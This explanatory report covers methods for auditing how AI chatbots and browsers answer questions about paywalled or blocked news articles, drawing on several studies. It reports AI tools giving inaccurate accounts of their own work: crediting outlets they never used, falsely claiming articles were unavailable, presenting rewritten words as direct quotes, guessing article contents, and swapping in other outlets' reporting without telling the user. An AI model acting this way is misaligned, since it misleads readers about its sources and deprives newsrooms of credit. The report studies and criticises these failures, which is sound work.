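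The table compares the main kinds of question. The examples about shopping malls come from Bridgman and Owen, and the last two come from Suzgun and colleagues.

| Question | Example | What a good answer shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify a quotation | An excerpt, with a request for its headline, publisher, date and address | The tool matched the words to the right page | Whether the tool can report what the article found |
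| General topic | "What's happening with suburban malls and condo development in the Greater Toronto Area?" | What an ordinary user would learn | Where the information came from |
| Details from the article | A question about a mall project cancelled after selling under 10% of its units | The tool found the particular event | Whether it found the details or repeated them |
| Named publisher | A request to explain the *Toronto Star*'s reporting on the cancellations | The tool connected the outlet with the story | Whether it used the outlet's article |
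| One fact, five options | When did a town councillor learn that his wife had survived a shooting? | The tool chose the article's version of the fact | Whether it found the fact or ruled out the other options |
| False premise | A question that credits a figure to the wrong organisation | The tool checked what the user told it | How often users make such mistakes |

The general question is closest to ordinary use, but it gives the auditor the least control. When asked about cancelled condominiums, the tool can draw on anything on the web about Toronto housing, not only the *Star*'s article. If the answer leaves out the *Star*'s findings, the tool may have been unable to read the article, or it may have read it and written about something else.

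Adding details from the article to the question makes it clearer which article is meant, but also gives the tool part of the answer. If the question includes the fact that a project sold under a tenth of its units, the tool can repeat that figure without consulting any source. An auditor can allow for this by scoring only the facts that were not in the question.

Naming the publisher in a question is the best way to find out whether a tool will disclose that it can't open an article, because another outlet's coverage wouldn't answer the question. Questions about restricted articles probably often contain false premises, since a reader who can't get past a paywall may know the story only from a headline or a friend's account.

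### The McGill test of 140 Canadian articles

Bridgman and Owen, at McGill University, took twenty articles from each of seven Canadian outlets. CBC News, Radio-Canada and La Presse Canadienne, the French name of the Canadian Press news agency, are free. The *Toronto Star*, *Montreal Gazette* and *National Post* charge readers, as does *The Logic*, a specialist publication on technology and business policy. All 140 articles dated from February 2026, after the training cutoff of every model in the test, so the models had to find the stories on the web. (In a separate part of the audit, the researchers turned web search off to test what the models had retained from training.)

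The researchers favoured long articles with original reporting. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, to pick out five to eight distinctive facts in each article. These were details, such as a minor witness's name or an exact sum, that help to identify the article an answer drew on. Claude Haiku 4.5 also wrote most of the questions, although it was one of the four models tested, along with GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast.

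The researchers asked three questions about each article: a general one, one containing some of the article's details, and one naming the publisher or headline. They asked each question with and without the added line "Please cite your sources." With four models and 140 articles, this made 3,360 queries. The researchers sent them on February 27 and 28, 2026 through the companies' APIs, the interfaces that let software query a model directly.

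The researchers had another model, GPT-5.2, compare each answer with the article and rate how much the answer revealed as verbatim, close paraphrase, partial, topic only or none. An answer in any of the first three categories counted as covering the article's distinctive reporting.

| Model | General question: covered distinctive reporting | General question: linked to a Canadian news site | General question: credited the original outlet | Publisher named, sources requested: linked to a Canadian news site | Publisher named, sources requested: credited the original outlet |
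|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 81% | 69% | 6% | 69% | 95% |
| Claude | 72% | 66% | 16% | 64% | 97% |
| Grok | 59% | 45% | 7% | 91% | 74% |
| ChatGPT | 54% | 29% | 1% | 59% | 86% |

The "general question" columns show the 560 answers in which the researchers didn't ask for sources. Those answers covered the distinctive reporting of paywalled articles 64% of the time and of free ones 70% of the time.

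### What 64% against 70% means

Bridgman and Owen conclude that paywalls do not protect content in a competitive news market. They mean that the information reaches AI users anyway, mostly because other outlets publish the same stories for free. The figures don't show that the tools got through 64% of the paywalls.

The researchers found some answers that cited paywalled URLs and reproduced long stretches of the text. They say they can't tell whether the models got through the paywall, used a stored copy or found the text on a free site. Only 1.6% of the 560 answers, or about nine, counted as verbatim, and 7.9% were close paraphrases.

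Most of the coverage was partial, with 56.8% of all answers containing some of the article's events or findings but not the full story. Such an answer might satisfy a reader, but it is much less than a copy of the article. Of the answers that covered an article's reporting, 51% also diverged from it in some way. These divergences aren't necessarily errors, because an answer that faithfully followed a different newspaper would also count as divergent.

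The scoring adds more uncertainty. GPT-5.2 scored the answers, including those from its own maker's product, and the researchers' instructions told it which articles were behind paywalls. A second model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5, scored the same answers and agreed fairly well, at 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Bridgman and Owen find it reassuring that nearly all the disagreements were between neighbouring categories. But "partial" and "topic only" are neighbouring categories, and the choice between them determines whether an answer counts as coverage. The researchers checked only 100 scored responses by hand, across both parts of the audit.

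The six-point gap between 64% and 70% is also within the margin of error, which would be about eight points either way if all 560 answers were independent. The true rate could then be anywhere from 14 points higher for free articles to two points higher for paywalled ones. The real margin is wider, because each article accounts for four answers, and a story that is easy for one model to find is easy for the others. The audit therefore can't rule out a paywall effect of ten points or more.

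The researchers also did not compare free and paywalled versions of the same story. The free group includes a news agency whose reports many other sites republish, and the paywalled group mixes three general newspapers with *The Logic*. Bridgman and Owen argue that a paywall works when no free substitute exists, which should apply more to *The Logic* than to a general newspaper. If so, an average over all four paywalled outlets will hide that difference.

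All these figures come from cheaper models. To check whether stronger ones behave differently, the researchers collected 407 answers from the companies' flagship models. They describe the result inconsistently. In a footnote, they report no significant difference on any outcome. In the methods section, they say that one of the four comparisons was significant, then call the rate of links to Canadian sites "non-significant" while giving it a p-value below 0.001. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the two groups behaved alike, so a value below 0.001 is strong evidence that they didn't. For paywalled coverage, the p-value was 0.65, which gives no sign of a difference, though a sample of 407 could miss a moderate one.

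### Linking, naming and crediting the right newsroom

Bridgman and Owen measured attribution in three ways. In reply to general questions, 52% of answers linked to at least one of the 76 Canadian news sites on the researchers' list, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text. Between 1% and 16%, depending on the model, credited the outlet that had published the article.

ChatGPT's rank among the four models depended on the measure. It was the most likely to name some Canadian source, doing so in 54% of its answers, but the least likely to credit the original outlet, which it did in only about 1%.

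Gemini credited the original outlet in 6% of answers but named any Canadian source in only 2%, which seems impossible. The 6% probably also counts source data that Google's system returns alongside the answer, while the 2% counts only the text. The audit's summaries also mix up the measures. The English version gives the range from 2% to 54% as the rate of naming any Canadian source, while the French version gives it as the rate of naming the original outlet.

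The rates for crediting the original outlet rose to between 74% and 97% when the question named the publisher and asked for sources. Bridgman and Owen take this as evidence that good attribution is technically possible and that its absence is a design choice. But supplying the publisher's name in the question weakens that evidence. A model asked about "the *Toronto Star*'s recent reporting" can write "the *Toronto Star* reported" without having found the article.

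The links are more informative, since a model can't copy them from the question. Grok's linking rate doubled from 45% to 91%, and ChatGPT's from 29% to 59%. Gemini's stayed at 69%, while Claude's fell from 66% to 64%. For those two, the more favourable question produced many more mentions of the publisher but no more links to Canadian news. A link counted in these figures could also lead to a Canadian outlet other than the publisher.

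### A small check on the consumer products

People normally use ChatGPT and Claude through an app or website, which may search differently from the API, so the researchers put the questions for five of the articles to the consumer versions of both, with web search on. Two of the five articles were behind paywalls, one from the *Toronto Star* and one from *The Logic*. Neither product reproduced either article's distinctive reporting, though Claude found some of the *Star*'s facts in *Toronto Life*, a free magazine.

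The four misses fit poorly with a 64% coverage rate. If each answer had an independent 64% chance of covering its article, the chance of all four missing would be about 2%. If the two products always succeeded or failed together on each article, that chance would rise to 13%. The researchers may also have judged these answers more strictly than GPT-5.2 judged the rest. The API results could overstate what people get from the consumer products, but four answers are too few to establish that.

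Some of the free articles also did poorly. Neither product found the one from Radio-Canada, and the one from La Presse Canadienne turned up only through English-language syndication. In these cases, language seems to have been a bigger obstacle than paywalls.

### The BBC test of 2,100 facts

Suzgun and colleagues asked for exact facts, which are easier to score than coverage. They collected the top fifteen articles from each of six BBC services (English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish) on each of fourteen days in February 2026. Gemini 3 Flash used the articles to write 25 multiple-choice questions per service each day. Each question asked for a detail such as a figure, a name or a place, and the wrong options included near misses and figures that belonged to something else. The researchers put each day's questions, 2,100 in total, to six chatbots that same day, with web search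 on.

| Chatbot | Correct | Correct despite a false premise | Noticed the false premise | Answers citing the BBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | Not tested | Not tested | Uncertain |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% | 28.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% | Uncertain |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | Not tested | Not tested | 0% |

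The scores in the "Correct" column are high for news only hours old. GPT-5 trailed the other leading models, but OpenAI had released a newer model, GPT-5.2, two months before the test.

These scores don't measure how often the chatbots found the BBC's article, or any article. When the researchers turned web search off for the English questions, the models still got 51% to 61% right, compared with 20% for blind guessing. Information from training about the people and places involved was often enough to work out the answer. The answer options also raised the scores. In a one-day check in April, accuracy fell from 87% to about 70% when the researchers removed them. An auditor who wants to know what a tool found should therefore leave out the options and run every question both with and without search.

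Most of the mistakes began with the search. The researchers attributed 39% of 1,497 errors to a failure to find relevant material and 33% to the use of a source that gave different details. One question was about a small detail of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The BBC reported that a town councillor heard nothing from his wife until after 5 pm. Gemini 3 Pro had sources about the shooting but apparently not this detail. It estimated from the time of the attack and the length of the lockdown that he heard from her at about 3:30 pm, and chose that option.

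An answer that differs from the article isn't always less accurate. The BBC wrote that Bad Bunny performed at the Super Bowl for an audience of 125 million, so the researchers marked 125 million correct. Gemini 3 Pro chose 135 million, but its answer also included ratings of about 125 million for the game and 128 million for the half-time show. If those ratings are right, neither the BBC's figure nor Gemini's choice is accurate for the half-time show. A question written from an article tests whether an answer agrees with that article, so an auditor who wants to measure accuracy has to check the article too.

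### Questions with a mistake in them

Over four days, the researchers also changed one detail in questions about US and Canadian news. One question asked what percentage of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, the White House had begun or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC had reported 53%, but the figure came from the Center for Progressive Reform. A chatbot that matched the number to the topic would pick 53% and confirm the wrong attribution. The correct response was that the question couldn't be answered as asked.

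The four chatbots in this test scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions, but between 19% and 70% on questions altered to include a false detail. GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time. Detecting the false detail did not ensure a correct answer. Claude detected 78% of them but answered only 46% of the questions correctly, while Grok detected fewer and answered more questions correctly.

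The researchers designed these questions to mislead, and each chatbot answered only 100 of them, so the scores aren't estimates of how often ordinary users get wrong answers. They also show that a chatbot's high score on well-formed questions is weak evidence of how well it will answer when the user misremembers the story.

### What the chatbots cited instead of the BBC

The researchers told the chatbots to cite their sources, but most of them rarely or never cited the BBC. Grok cited it in 28.5% of its answers and GPT-5 in 0.2%, while Claude and GPT-4o mini never did. Gemini's rates are uncertain because its links pass through Google redirects, which hide the final address from an automated count.

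Across all six chatbots, the English Wikipedia was the most cited site, even though five of the six BBC services publish in other languages. Claude often cited the Indian news site Aaj Tak on Hindi questions and the Belarusian site Zerkalo on Russian ones. GPT-4o mini relied heavily on Al Jazeera for Arabic. In Hindi, where every chatbot did worst, the English Wikipedia received more citations than any Hindi news outlet. The sources cited in place of the BBC sometimes gave different facts. For example, BBC Hindi reported that 7% of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, while English-language sources put the share at 10% to 12%. The researchers sent all the questions from servers in the United States, which may have skewed the search results towards English.

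Crawler blocks are a plausible reason for the missing BBC citations. Suzgun and colleagues note that the BBC enforces robots.txt restrictions and has threatened legal action against Perplexity, and that companies that comply with the restrictions will tend to cite it less. They suggest that Grok cited the BBC more because xAI takes a looser approach to crawling. To support this, they cite a report by the security company DataDome that one request to Grok produced sixteen visits from twelve network addresses, none identified as xAI's.

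But the researchers don't report which of the six chatbots were barred under the BBC's rules during the test, so readers can't compare each chatbot's citation rate with its access to the site. The researchers chose the BBC partly because search engines index it well, which should make its facts easy to find, but they acknowledge that its restrictions may make it harder to retrieve than less protected outlets. Blocking could explain the results, but the study didn't test whether it does.

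The results do show that a chatbot can answer most questions about the BBC's reporting without citing the BBC. Claude got 90% right and GPT-5 got 85%. (A footnote in the study refers to three chatbots that "exceed 84% accuracy", but the third, GPT-4o mini, scored only 69%.) So if a publisher blocks crawlers, the facts it reported can still reach chatbot users through other outlets, without the publisher being named.

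### When the broadcasters lifted their blocks

The EBU and BBC study helps separate access problems from other problems. Many of the 22 broadcasters normally use technical blocks against AI assistants. They lifted these blocks while they collected answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, from May 24 to June 10, 2025, and then restored them. The organisers also chose questions on which most of the broadcasters had published something the assistants could use.

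Each broadcaster asked the assistants the same thirty questions, such as "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?", and told them to use that broadcaster's sources where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found that 45% had at least one significant issue, meaning one that could materially mislead a reader. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while no other assistant exceeded 24%.

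The 45% isn't comparable with the scores on the BBC test, because a journalist could mark down an answer with every fact right for lacking a link or leaving out a point of view. The 20% for accuracy is a closer comparison, but the products were also older. They had been improving, at least on the BBC's own questions, where the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in this study, even though the BBC had switched from paid to free versions of three of the assistants.

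Many serious errors remained after crawler blocks were lifted, which suggests that the blocks were not the main cause of bad answers. Many of these errors had nothing to do with access. Perplexity linked to a BBC article about a refuse collectors' strike in Birmingham but rewrote a union leader's words and presented them as a direct quotation. Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. Of the answers that used a broadcaster's content as a source, 15% misrepresented it.

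Telling the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's sources also led to false credits. Gemini told CBC that "CBC News reports" linked the Los Angeles fires to climate change, but none of its five sources came from CBC. The journalists found incorrect or unverifiable sourcing claims in 54% of Gemini's answers. This is a good reason to be cautious about the McGill finding that Gemini credited the outlet 95% of the time when the question named it. The McGill test used a newer model, but the researchers counted whether the outlet's name appeared, not whether the credit was deserved.

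The study shows that permission to read articles doesn't guarantee reliable answers, but it can't measure how much permission helps, because the broadcasters didn't ask the same questions with their blocks in place. It also doesn't record how long before the test each broadcaster removed its blocks. A search index may take days or weeks to collect pages it couldn't visit before, so some articles may have stayed out of reach even with the blocks off. Other publishers' blocks remained in force throughout.

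The assistants' statements about access were unreliable too. Perplexity told the Portuguese broadcaster RTP that it had no information on why people hate Tesla, although RTP had published articles on the subject. ChatGPT wrongly claimed that Germany's ZDF had nothing on the World Cup. Norway's NRK received answers that its content was inaccessible, followed by search results that included NRK pages. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion to the study, lists such false claims about availability as a separate type of error. An auditor can catch them by comparing each claim with the access record and searching the publisher's site for the story.

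## Tracing an answer to copies and secondary coverage

An answer about a blocked article often contains some of the article's findings but links only to other websites. An auditor who has the article can open the linked pages and see which ones could have supplied each finding. This narrows down the tool's possible sources and often shows where the publisher's name was left out, but it doesn't prove which pages the tool read.

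### A tracing procedure

The auditor first lists the article's distinctive facts, as Bridgman and Owen did, preferably before looking at the answer. The list must exclude anything already in the question and anything from a press release, because every outlet that received the release has the same facts. Mistakes are especially useful. If the article misspells a witness's name and the answer repeats the misspelling, the name very probably came from that article or a copy of it. A correct spelling is weaker evidence because two reporters could easily arrive at it independently.

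The next step is to open every page the tool cited and mark which of the facts it contains. The visible links may be incomplete. In about 5% of the McGill answers, the API returned source data that referred to the original outlet although the text of the answer never mentioned it, so an auditor using an API should save that data as well. Reading the pages is also better than relying on a text search. Bridgman and Owen searched automatically for the listed facts and for any run of four or more words shared with the article, but this caught only a fraction of the coverage because the models mostly paraphrased.

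Some facts in the answer may not appear on any cited page. They may come from a page the tool read but didn't cite, from the model's training data, or from a guess. These facts should stay in the record as untraced, because assigning them to the most likely page would record a source that hasn't been confirmed.

Publication dates then show which way the information could have travelled. If a page came out before the article and contains the same fact, it can't have taken the fact from the article. Either the article's reporter took it from that page or both drew on something else, such as a court filing. The date printed on a page isn't always reliable, because it may be the date of the last update, and a site that copies articles can print any date. A snapshot in the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library of saved web pages, is better evidence because it shows the page existed by that day.

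For news articles, such snapshots are becoming scarcer. The *New York Times* blocks the Archive's crawlers, and the *Guardian* has restricted access to its archived articles to make them harder for AI companies to collect, according to Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*. In June 2026, Techdirt reported that more than 340 local news sites in the US were limiting the Archive's access. These restrictions close one route by which copies might reach AI tools, but they also remove the dated copies auditors would use for their checks. Auditors should therefore save both the article and the cited pages on the day of the test.

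Finally, the auditor classifies each page as the original, a syndicated copy, an unauthorised copy or secondary coverage. A credit line usually marks a syndicated copy, though only the publisher can confirm that it gave permission. A social media comment about the article is secondary coverage, but a screenshot of its text is an unauthorised copy. The auditor should also note whether secondary coverage credits the article or relies on its own reporting. For example, a magazine might summarise a newspaper's scoop, while a rival newspaper might interview the same people itself.

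### The Toronto Star's facts in Toronto Life

In the McGill audit, Bridgman and Owen asked the consumer version of Claude about the *Toronto Star*'s article on suburban mall condominiums. Claude found facts about the cancelled project at Cloverdale Mall but credited them to the free magazine *Toronto Life*.

The published audit contains two details that could go on the list of distinctive facts: the cancellation, and the sale of fewer than 10% of the units at what appears to be the same project. But both also appear in one of the three questions the researchers wrote about the article, and the researchers don't specify which question they gave Claude. If it was that one, neither detail would count, and the auditor would need others, such as a buyer's name.

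Bridgman and Owen describe the cited page, from *Toronto Life*, as a secondary source. They don't give the article's date, and it matters who published first. If the magazine did, Claude may have been right to credit it, and the *Star*'s fact was less distinctive than it seemed. If the magazine followed the *Star* and credited it, Claude left out a credit that was on the page. If the magazine followed the *Star* without crediting it, Claude couldn't have learned from the page where the facts came from.

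The case therefore shows that a paywalled newspaper's facts can reach a reader under a free magazine's name. Either Claude or the magazine could have left out the credit, and an auditor who had saved the *Toronto Life* page could quickly find out which.

### Copies that took the original's place

In the Tow Center's two quotation tests, tools sometimes cited a copy of the whole article. The table shows what relationship each publisher had with the company that made the tool.

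| Publisher | Position at the time | Tool and year | Page cited | Kind of page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | Blocking and suing OpenAI | ChatGPT, 2024 | DMS Retail | Unauthorised copy |
| *USA Today* | Blocking ChatGPT's crawler | ChatGPT, 2025 | Yahoo News | Syndicated copy |
| *MIT Technology Review* | Allowing OpenAI's search crawler | ChatGPT, 2024 | *Government Technology* | Syndicated copy |
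| *Texas Tribune* | Partner of Perplexity | Perplexity Pro, 2025 | Syndicated versions, for three of ten excerpts | Syndicated copies |
| *Texas Tribune* | Partner of Perplexity | Perplexity (free), 2025 | An unofficial version, for one of ten excerpts | Apparently an unauthorised copy |

The researchers asked ChatGPT for the source of a quotation from the *New York Times* article, a long interactive piece about an endangered species of whale. According to CJR, ChatGPT cited DMS Retail, a website that had plagiarised the entire text without naming the *Times*. The *Times*'s block on OpenAI's crawlers did not cover the copy, so the newspaper would have had to find it and get it taken down.

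ChatGPT cited a copy of the *USA Today* article that Yahoo News had republished with permission, while the newspaper's own site was blocking ChatGPT's crawler. A syndicated page usually names the original publisher, so a reader who follows the link can still learn who did the reporting, but Yahoo gets the visit. *USA Today* could make its opt-out more effective by requiring Yahoo to block the same crawlers or by ending the syndication. Either would probably reduce the money or audience it gets from syndication.

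When ChatGPT cited a copy of an *MIT Technology Review* article, the magazine lost credit for its work. Mat Honan, its editor in chief, told CJR that he had also seen AI tools cite rewritten versions of articles, and that even when such a citation is technically correct, it doesn't lead to the publisher's own version. CJR suggests that ChatGPT uses questionable sources because it can't open blocked articles. That may explain the whale case, but *MIT Technology Review* hadn't blocked the search crawler.

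The *Texas Tribune* had a partnership with Perplexity, and an ordinary search would have found the original articles. Yet the two versions of Perplexity cited copies in four of their twenty answers about the paper. The *Columbia Journalism Review* points out that such citations deprive a publisher of credit and possibly visits. Perplexity also shares revenue with publishers in its programme, so a publisher could lose money if its share depends on citations of its own pages.

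Copies also make corrections less dependable. This is an inference from how copying works, since none of the Tow Center's published examples concerns a corrected article. A publisher can correct its own page at once, but Yahoo News or *Government Technology* might receive the change automatically or have to make it by hand, depending on the arrangement. DMS Retail took the article without asking and has no reason to look for corrections, and neither does whoever republished the *Texas Tribune* article unofficially. An auditor could measure the effect by asking about articles that publishers corrected after copies had spread and recording which version each answer follows.

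The labels in the 2025 test had no category for copies, so an auditor who borrows them should add one. A reader can check the quotation through a link to Yahoo News but not through an invented address. For *USA Today*, though, the working link may be worse, because it shows that the article is still available to a tool the newspaper had blocked.

### Three articles in Atlas and Comet

The quotation tests used chatbots, but in October 2025 Aisvarya Chandrasekar and Klaudia Jaźwińska of the Tow Center tried restricted articles in the AI browsers Atlas and Comet. CJR describes the results for three articles, and Atlas handled each one differently.

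The first was the subscriber-only *MIT Technology Review* article. Both browsers returned it in full, although the ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Perplexity replied that they could not open it. The client-side paywall had let the text through, so the browsers did not need a copy. The magazine would also have had trouble blocking them, because a rule that did so might have blocked human readers using Chrome.

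MediaPost's *Pushing Past The Paywall*, citing Madhyamam's *AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas and Comet can bypass paywalls*, reports that the technology site Gadgets 360 repeated the request after CJR's article appeared and could not get access. The companies might have changed their browsers in the meantime, or the magazine might have changed its paywall. The browsers might also have given different answers on different attempts. CJR's result shows that the browsers could return the article, but one success doesn't establish how reliably they did it.

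The second article came from *PCMag*, whose parent company, Ziff Davis, had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement that April. When the researchers asked Atlas to summarise the article, it assembled a composite from tweets about the article, syndicated versions, citations in other outlets and related coverage. Atlas appeared to be restricted from reading articles from companies that were suing OpenAI, but Comet showed no sign of this restriction. A crawler block alone can't explain the restriction, because *MIT Technology Review* also blocked crawlers and Atlas still read its article.

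The third article was from the *New York Times*, which was also suing OpenAI. Atlas again produced a summary, this time of what the *Guardian*, the *Washington Post*, Reuters and the Associated Press had reported on the subject.

Anyone who repeats the test will need a fresh browser profile. OpenAI told users that ChatGPT would remember key details from pages they browsed in Atlas, even if the publisher had blocked OpenAI from training on them. If the auditor has already opened the article in the same profile to list its distinctive facts, a later answer could draw on that visit, making it look as though the tool had found the facts on the web.

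### Rebuilding an article or changing the question

In its *PCMag* answer, Atlas tried to reconstruct the article the user had asked about, so an auditor could compare the answer with the article and mark each point right or wrong. In its *New York Times* answer, Atlas instead described what four other outlets had reported about the subject. Every sentence of such an answer could be accurate and the reader might still learn nothing about what the *Times* had found. This kind of answer needs its own label, because marking it as a correct summary would be too generous and marking it as full of errors would be unfair to the other outlets' reporting.

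The list of distinctive facts helps to distinguish a reconstruction from an answer to a changed question. A reconstruction contains some facts that came from the original, through copies or people who quoted it, while an answer to a changed question contains mostly what the other outlets found themselves. The cited outlets alone aren't enough to distinguish them, because if the *Guardian* had followed up a *Times* investigation and credited it, a summary of the *Guardian*'s report would include some of the investigation's findings.

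The auditor should also record whether the tool told the reader about the change. If it explains that it can't open the *Times* article and offers other outlets' reporting on the same events, the reader can decide whether that is good enough. Without that explanation, a reader who asked for a summary of the article will reasonably assume they got one.

The Decoder's *OpenAI’s Atlas browser sidesteps NYT and PCMag blocks* interprets the results as Atlas steering users towards the publisher's competitors. Three of the four outlets in the *New York Times* example had licensing agreements with OpenAI. This is weak evidence that Atlas favours OpenAI's partners, because it comes from one answer about one article, and the four outlets are among the largest English-language news organisations and would rank high in a search on most major stories regardless of any deal. A proper test would compare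 the share of licensed outlets in the tool's answers about perhaps fifty blocked articles with their share in ordinary search results on the same subjects.

The effect on the publisher is the same whatever the motive. CJR describes the position as a catch-22, because even if a publisher keeps the agent away from an article, the agent sends the reader to someone else's.

### Van Ess's test of scattered fragments

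CJR credits Henk van Ess, an expert in online research, with first documenting this kind of reconstruction in July 2025. He observed that AI agents could piece an article together from "digital breadcrumbs", his term for the traces it leaves elsewhere on the web.

In June, Van Ess tested how well AI tools could reconstruct news articles from publicly available material, according to Tom's Guide's *AI chatbots are changing how we access paywalled news*. He took his outlets from the "100k Club", Press Gazette's list of news publishers with large numbers of paying digital subscribers. ChatGPT and Perplexity accurately summarized the articles in up to half of the cases, including articles from *The Atlantic*, the *New York Times* and the *Financial Times*. They did best when people had already discussed or excerpted the article online.

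"Up to half" is an upper limit, and the average may have been much lower. Tom's Guide doesn't report how many articles van Ess used or what he counted as accurate, so readers can't calculate a margin of error or compare the result with the McGill audit's coverage rates. The products are also more than a year old. The pattern is more useful than the number because an auditor can test whether reconstructions improve as public discussion of an article grows. Before asking any questions, the auditor can count the copies, posts and follow-up reports that a search finds for each article, and later compare scores for widely discussed articles with scores for articles that nobody mentioned.

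The wording of a request affects which fragments a tool finds. Tom's Guide notes that xAI's Grok is especially good at finding screenshots of subscriber-only articles posted on X, and suggests asking it what people said about an article instead of asking for a summary. Asking what people said is a request for secondary coverage, but it may also turn up an unauthorised copy. An auditor comparing several tools should therefore use the same wording for each.

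Tom's Guide warns that the results can be vague or fabricated when an article is behind a strict paywall and has no public excerpts. The tool may infer the contents from the headline and the outlet's past coverage.

### What reconstruction loses and distorts

People who post about an investigation tend to repeat its headline finding and perhaps its most striking quotation. They are less likely to repeat how the reporters obtained their documents, what the accused company replied, or which part of the evidence was weak. An answer pieced together from such secondary coverage will probably contain the main claim but omit much of what a reader would need to judge it. This would fit the McGill results, in which most answers that covered an article's reporting covered only part of it, although Bridgman and Owen didn't record which kinds of facts were missing.

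Even a complete copy of the text can omit a good deal of the article. The DMS Retail version of the whale article had every word but none of the visual storytelling, so a summary based on it would miss anything the *Times* had shown only in its graphics.

A composite can also mix up who said what. The tweets that Atlas used for the *PCMag* article were other people's comments on it, and commenters may exaggerate or dispute what an article says. If a tool merges their comments with the article's contents, the reader may mistake a critic's opinion for the magazine's finding. Figures can get mixed up too, because another outlet may have used a different estimate or an earlier count. A summary might combine one newspaper's death toll with another's explanation of the cause, a combination that no newsroom published.

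Auditors can measure these problems with the same list of distinctive facts. Suppose an article has eight such facts and the question supplied one, leaving seven to score. An answer that gives three correctly, changes one and omits three has kept 43% of the seven and altered 25% of the four it gave. The two percentages are worth reporting separately because a reader can look up a missing fact but has no reason to check an altered one that looks right.

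People should do this scoring, at least for a sample. Agreement between the two AI models that scored the McGill answers was lowest on factual accuracy, at 0.50 (1 would be perfect agreement), compared with 0.78 on how much of an article an answer had reproduced. Automatic scoring therefore seems better at measuring how much a reconstruction covers than at catching its errors.

### Whether tools should reconstruct articles at all

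The main argument for reconstruction is that nobody owns the facts. Copyright generally protects the wording of an article, not the events it reports, and newspapers follow up each other's scoops. If other outlets have published the facts openly, a tool seems to have little reason to withhold them because one version is behind a paywall. A reader with a single question is also unlikely to subscribe to get the answer.

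Some evidence suggests that readers accept the compromise. The Columbia Journalism Review reported in February 2026 that people who ask AI about the news know the answers are imperfect but keep asking. Stanford HAI reported high scores from the BBC test, which suggests the answers can also be good, but a tool that can pick the right figure from a list may still give a poor account of a nine-thousand-word article.

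A. G. Sulzberger, the publisher of the *New York Times*, makes the opposing case in the Reuters Institute's *Why (and how) news publishers should fight AI platforms*. He accuses technology companies of taking journalism without permission or payment and repackaging it as their own, which draws audience and revenue away from newsrooms. He fears that fewer and fewer journalists will be left to do original reporting, which is expensive. The *Times* is suing OpenAI and so has a direct interest in the argument, but the economic point doesn't depend on how a court rules, because a reader who already has the findings has less reason to pay for the article, even if the tool took every fact lawfully from other outlets.

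The accusation of theft depends much more on where the AI tool got its information. It fits an answer based on the plagiarised whale article far better than one based on the Associated Press's own reporting. Syndicated copies fall in between, because the publisher agreed to the copy but not necessarily to its use by an AI tool. Two answers with identical facts can therefore raise quite different objections, which is a practical reason to trace answers page by page.

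The law on summaries is less settled than the principle about facts suggests. *Like Company v. Google* is the first case on generative AI and copyright that a national court has referred to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The case concerns whether a chatbot infringes press publishers' rights by generating summaries of their articles. Bonadio, Guadamuz and colleagues (2026) analyse it in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a study funded by Google.

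Whatever the courts decide, the argument that anyone may reuse facts doesn't justify leaving out the newsroom that uncovered them. Newspapers commonly name a rival when they follow up its scoop. Similarly, a tool that can't open the *Star*'s article could cite *Toronto Life* as its source and, if the magazine credits the *Star*, name the newspaper too. That would answer the complaint about credit, but the *Star* would still lose the reader's visit.

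## Recognising an answer built on guesswork

Some blocked articles have no copies or comments that a tool can find. The tool can still produce a fluent summary by guessing, and a good guess looks much like a vague but genuine summary.

### What goes into a guess

The request often contains enough information for a model to guess the article's contents. Many news sites build an article's address from its date, section and headline. An address ending in "2026/11/14/business/harbour-bridge-cost-inquiry" (an invented example) is enough for a model to infer that the business section covered an inquiry into the cost of a bridge. Its training data contains many stories about cost overruns, so it can add an auditor's report, a minister who defends the project and a contractor who blames inflation. If the bridge was in the news before the training cutoff, the model may also supply the real minister's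 name and the original budget.

Bridgman and Owen found generic filler in a part of the McGill audit that tested models without web search. In the models' answers, funerals drew "thousands of mourners" and cabinet shuffles followed "scandals and controversies". Such details are a warning sign because they would suit almost any story of the same type.

Details from older coverage are harder to spot because they are specific and often true. A summary that names the right minister can look as if it came from the article. The auditor's list of distinctive facts should therefore leave out anything other outlets published before the article appeared.

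### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace guessing to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to predict text. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur constantly, but a person's birthday can't be worked out from other people's birthdays. Under simplified assumptions, the authors show that the share of such facts a model gets wrong after this stage should be at least about the share that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should invent at least 20% of birthdays. The authors also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

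The distinctive facts in a news article, such as a witness's name or an exact sum, are often one-off details. If the article is blocked or new, those details may not be in the model's training data.

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual scoring discourages it. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing beats declining whenever *p* is above zero. In a review of ten popular benchmarks, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Web search doesn't remove the incentive, because a guess still scores better than an admission when the search finds nothing useful.

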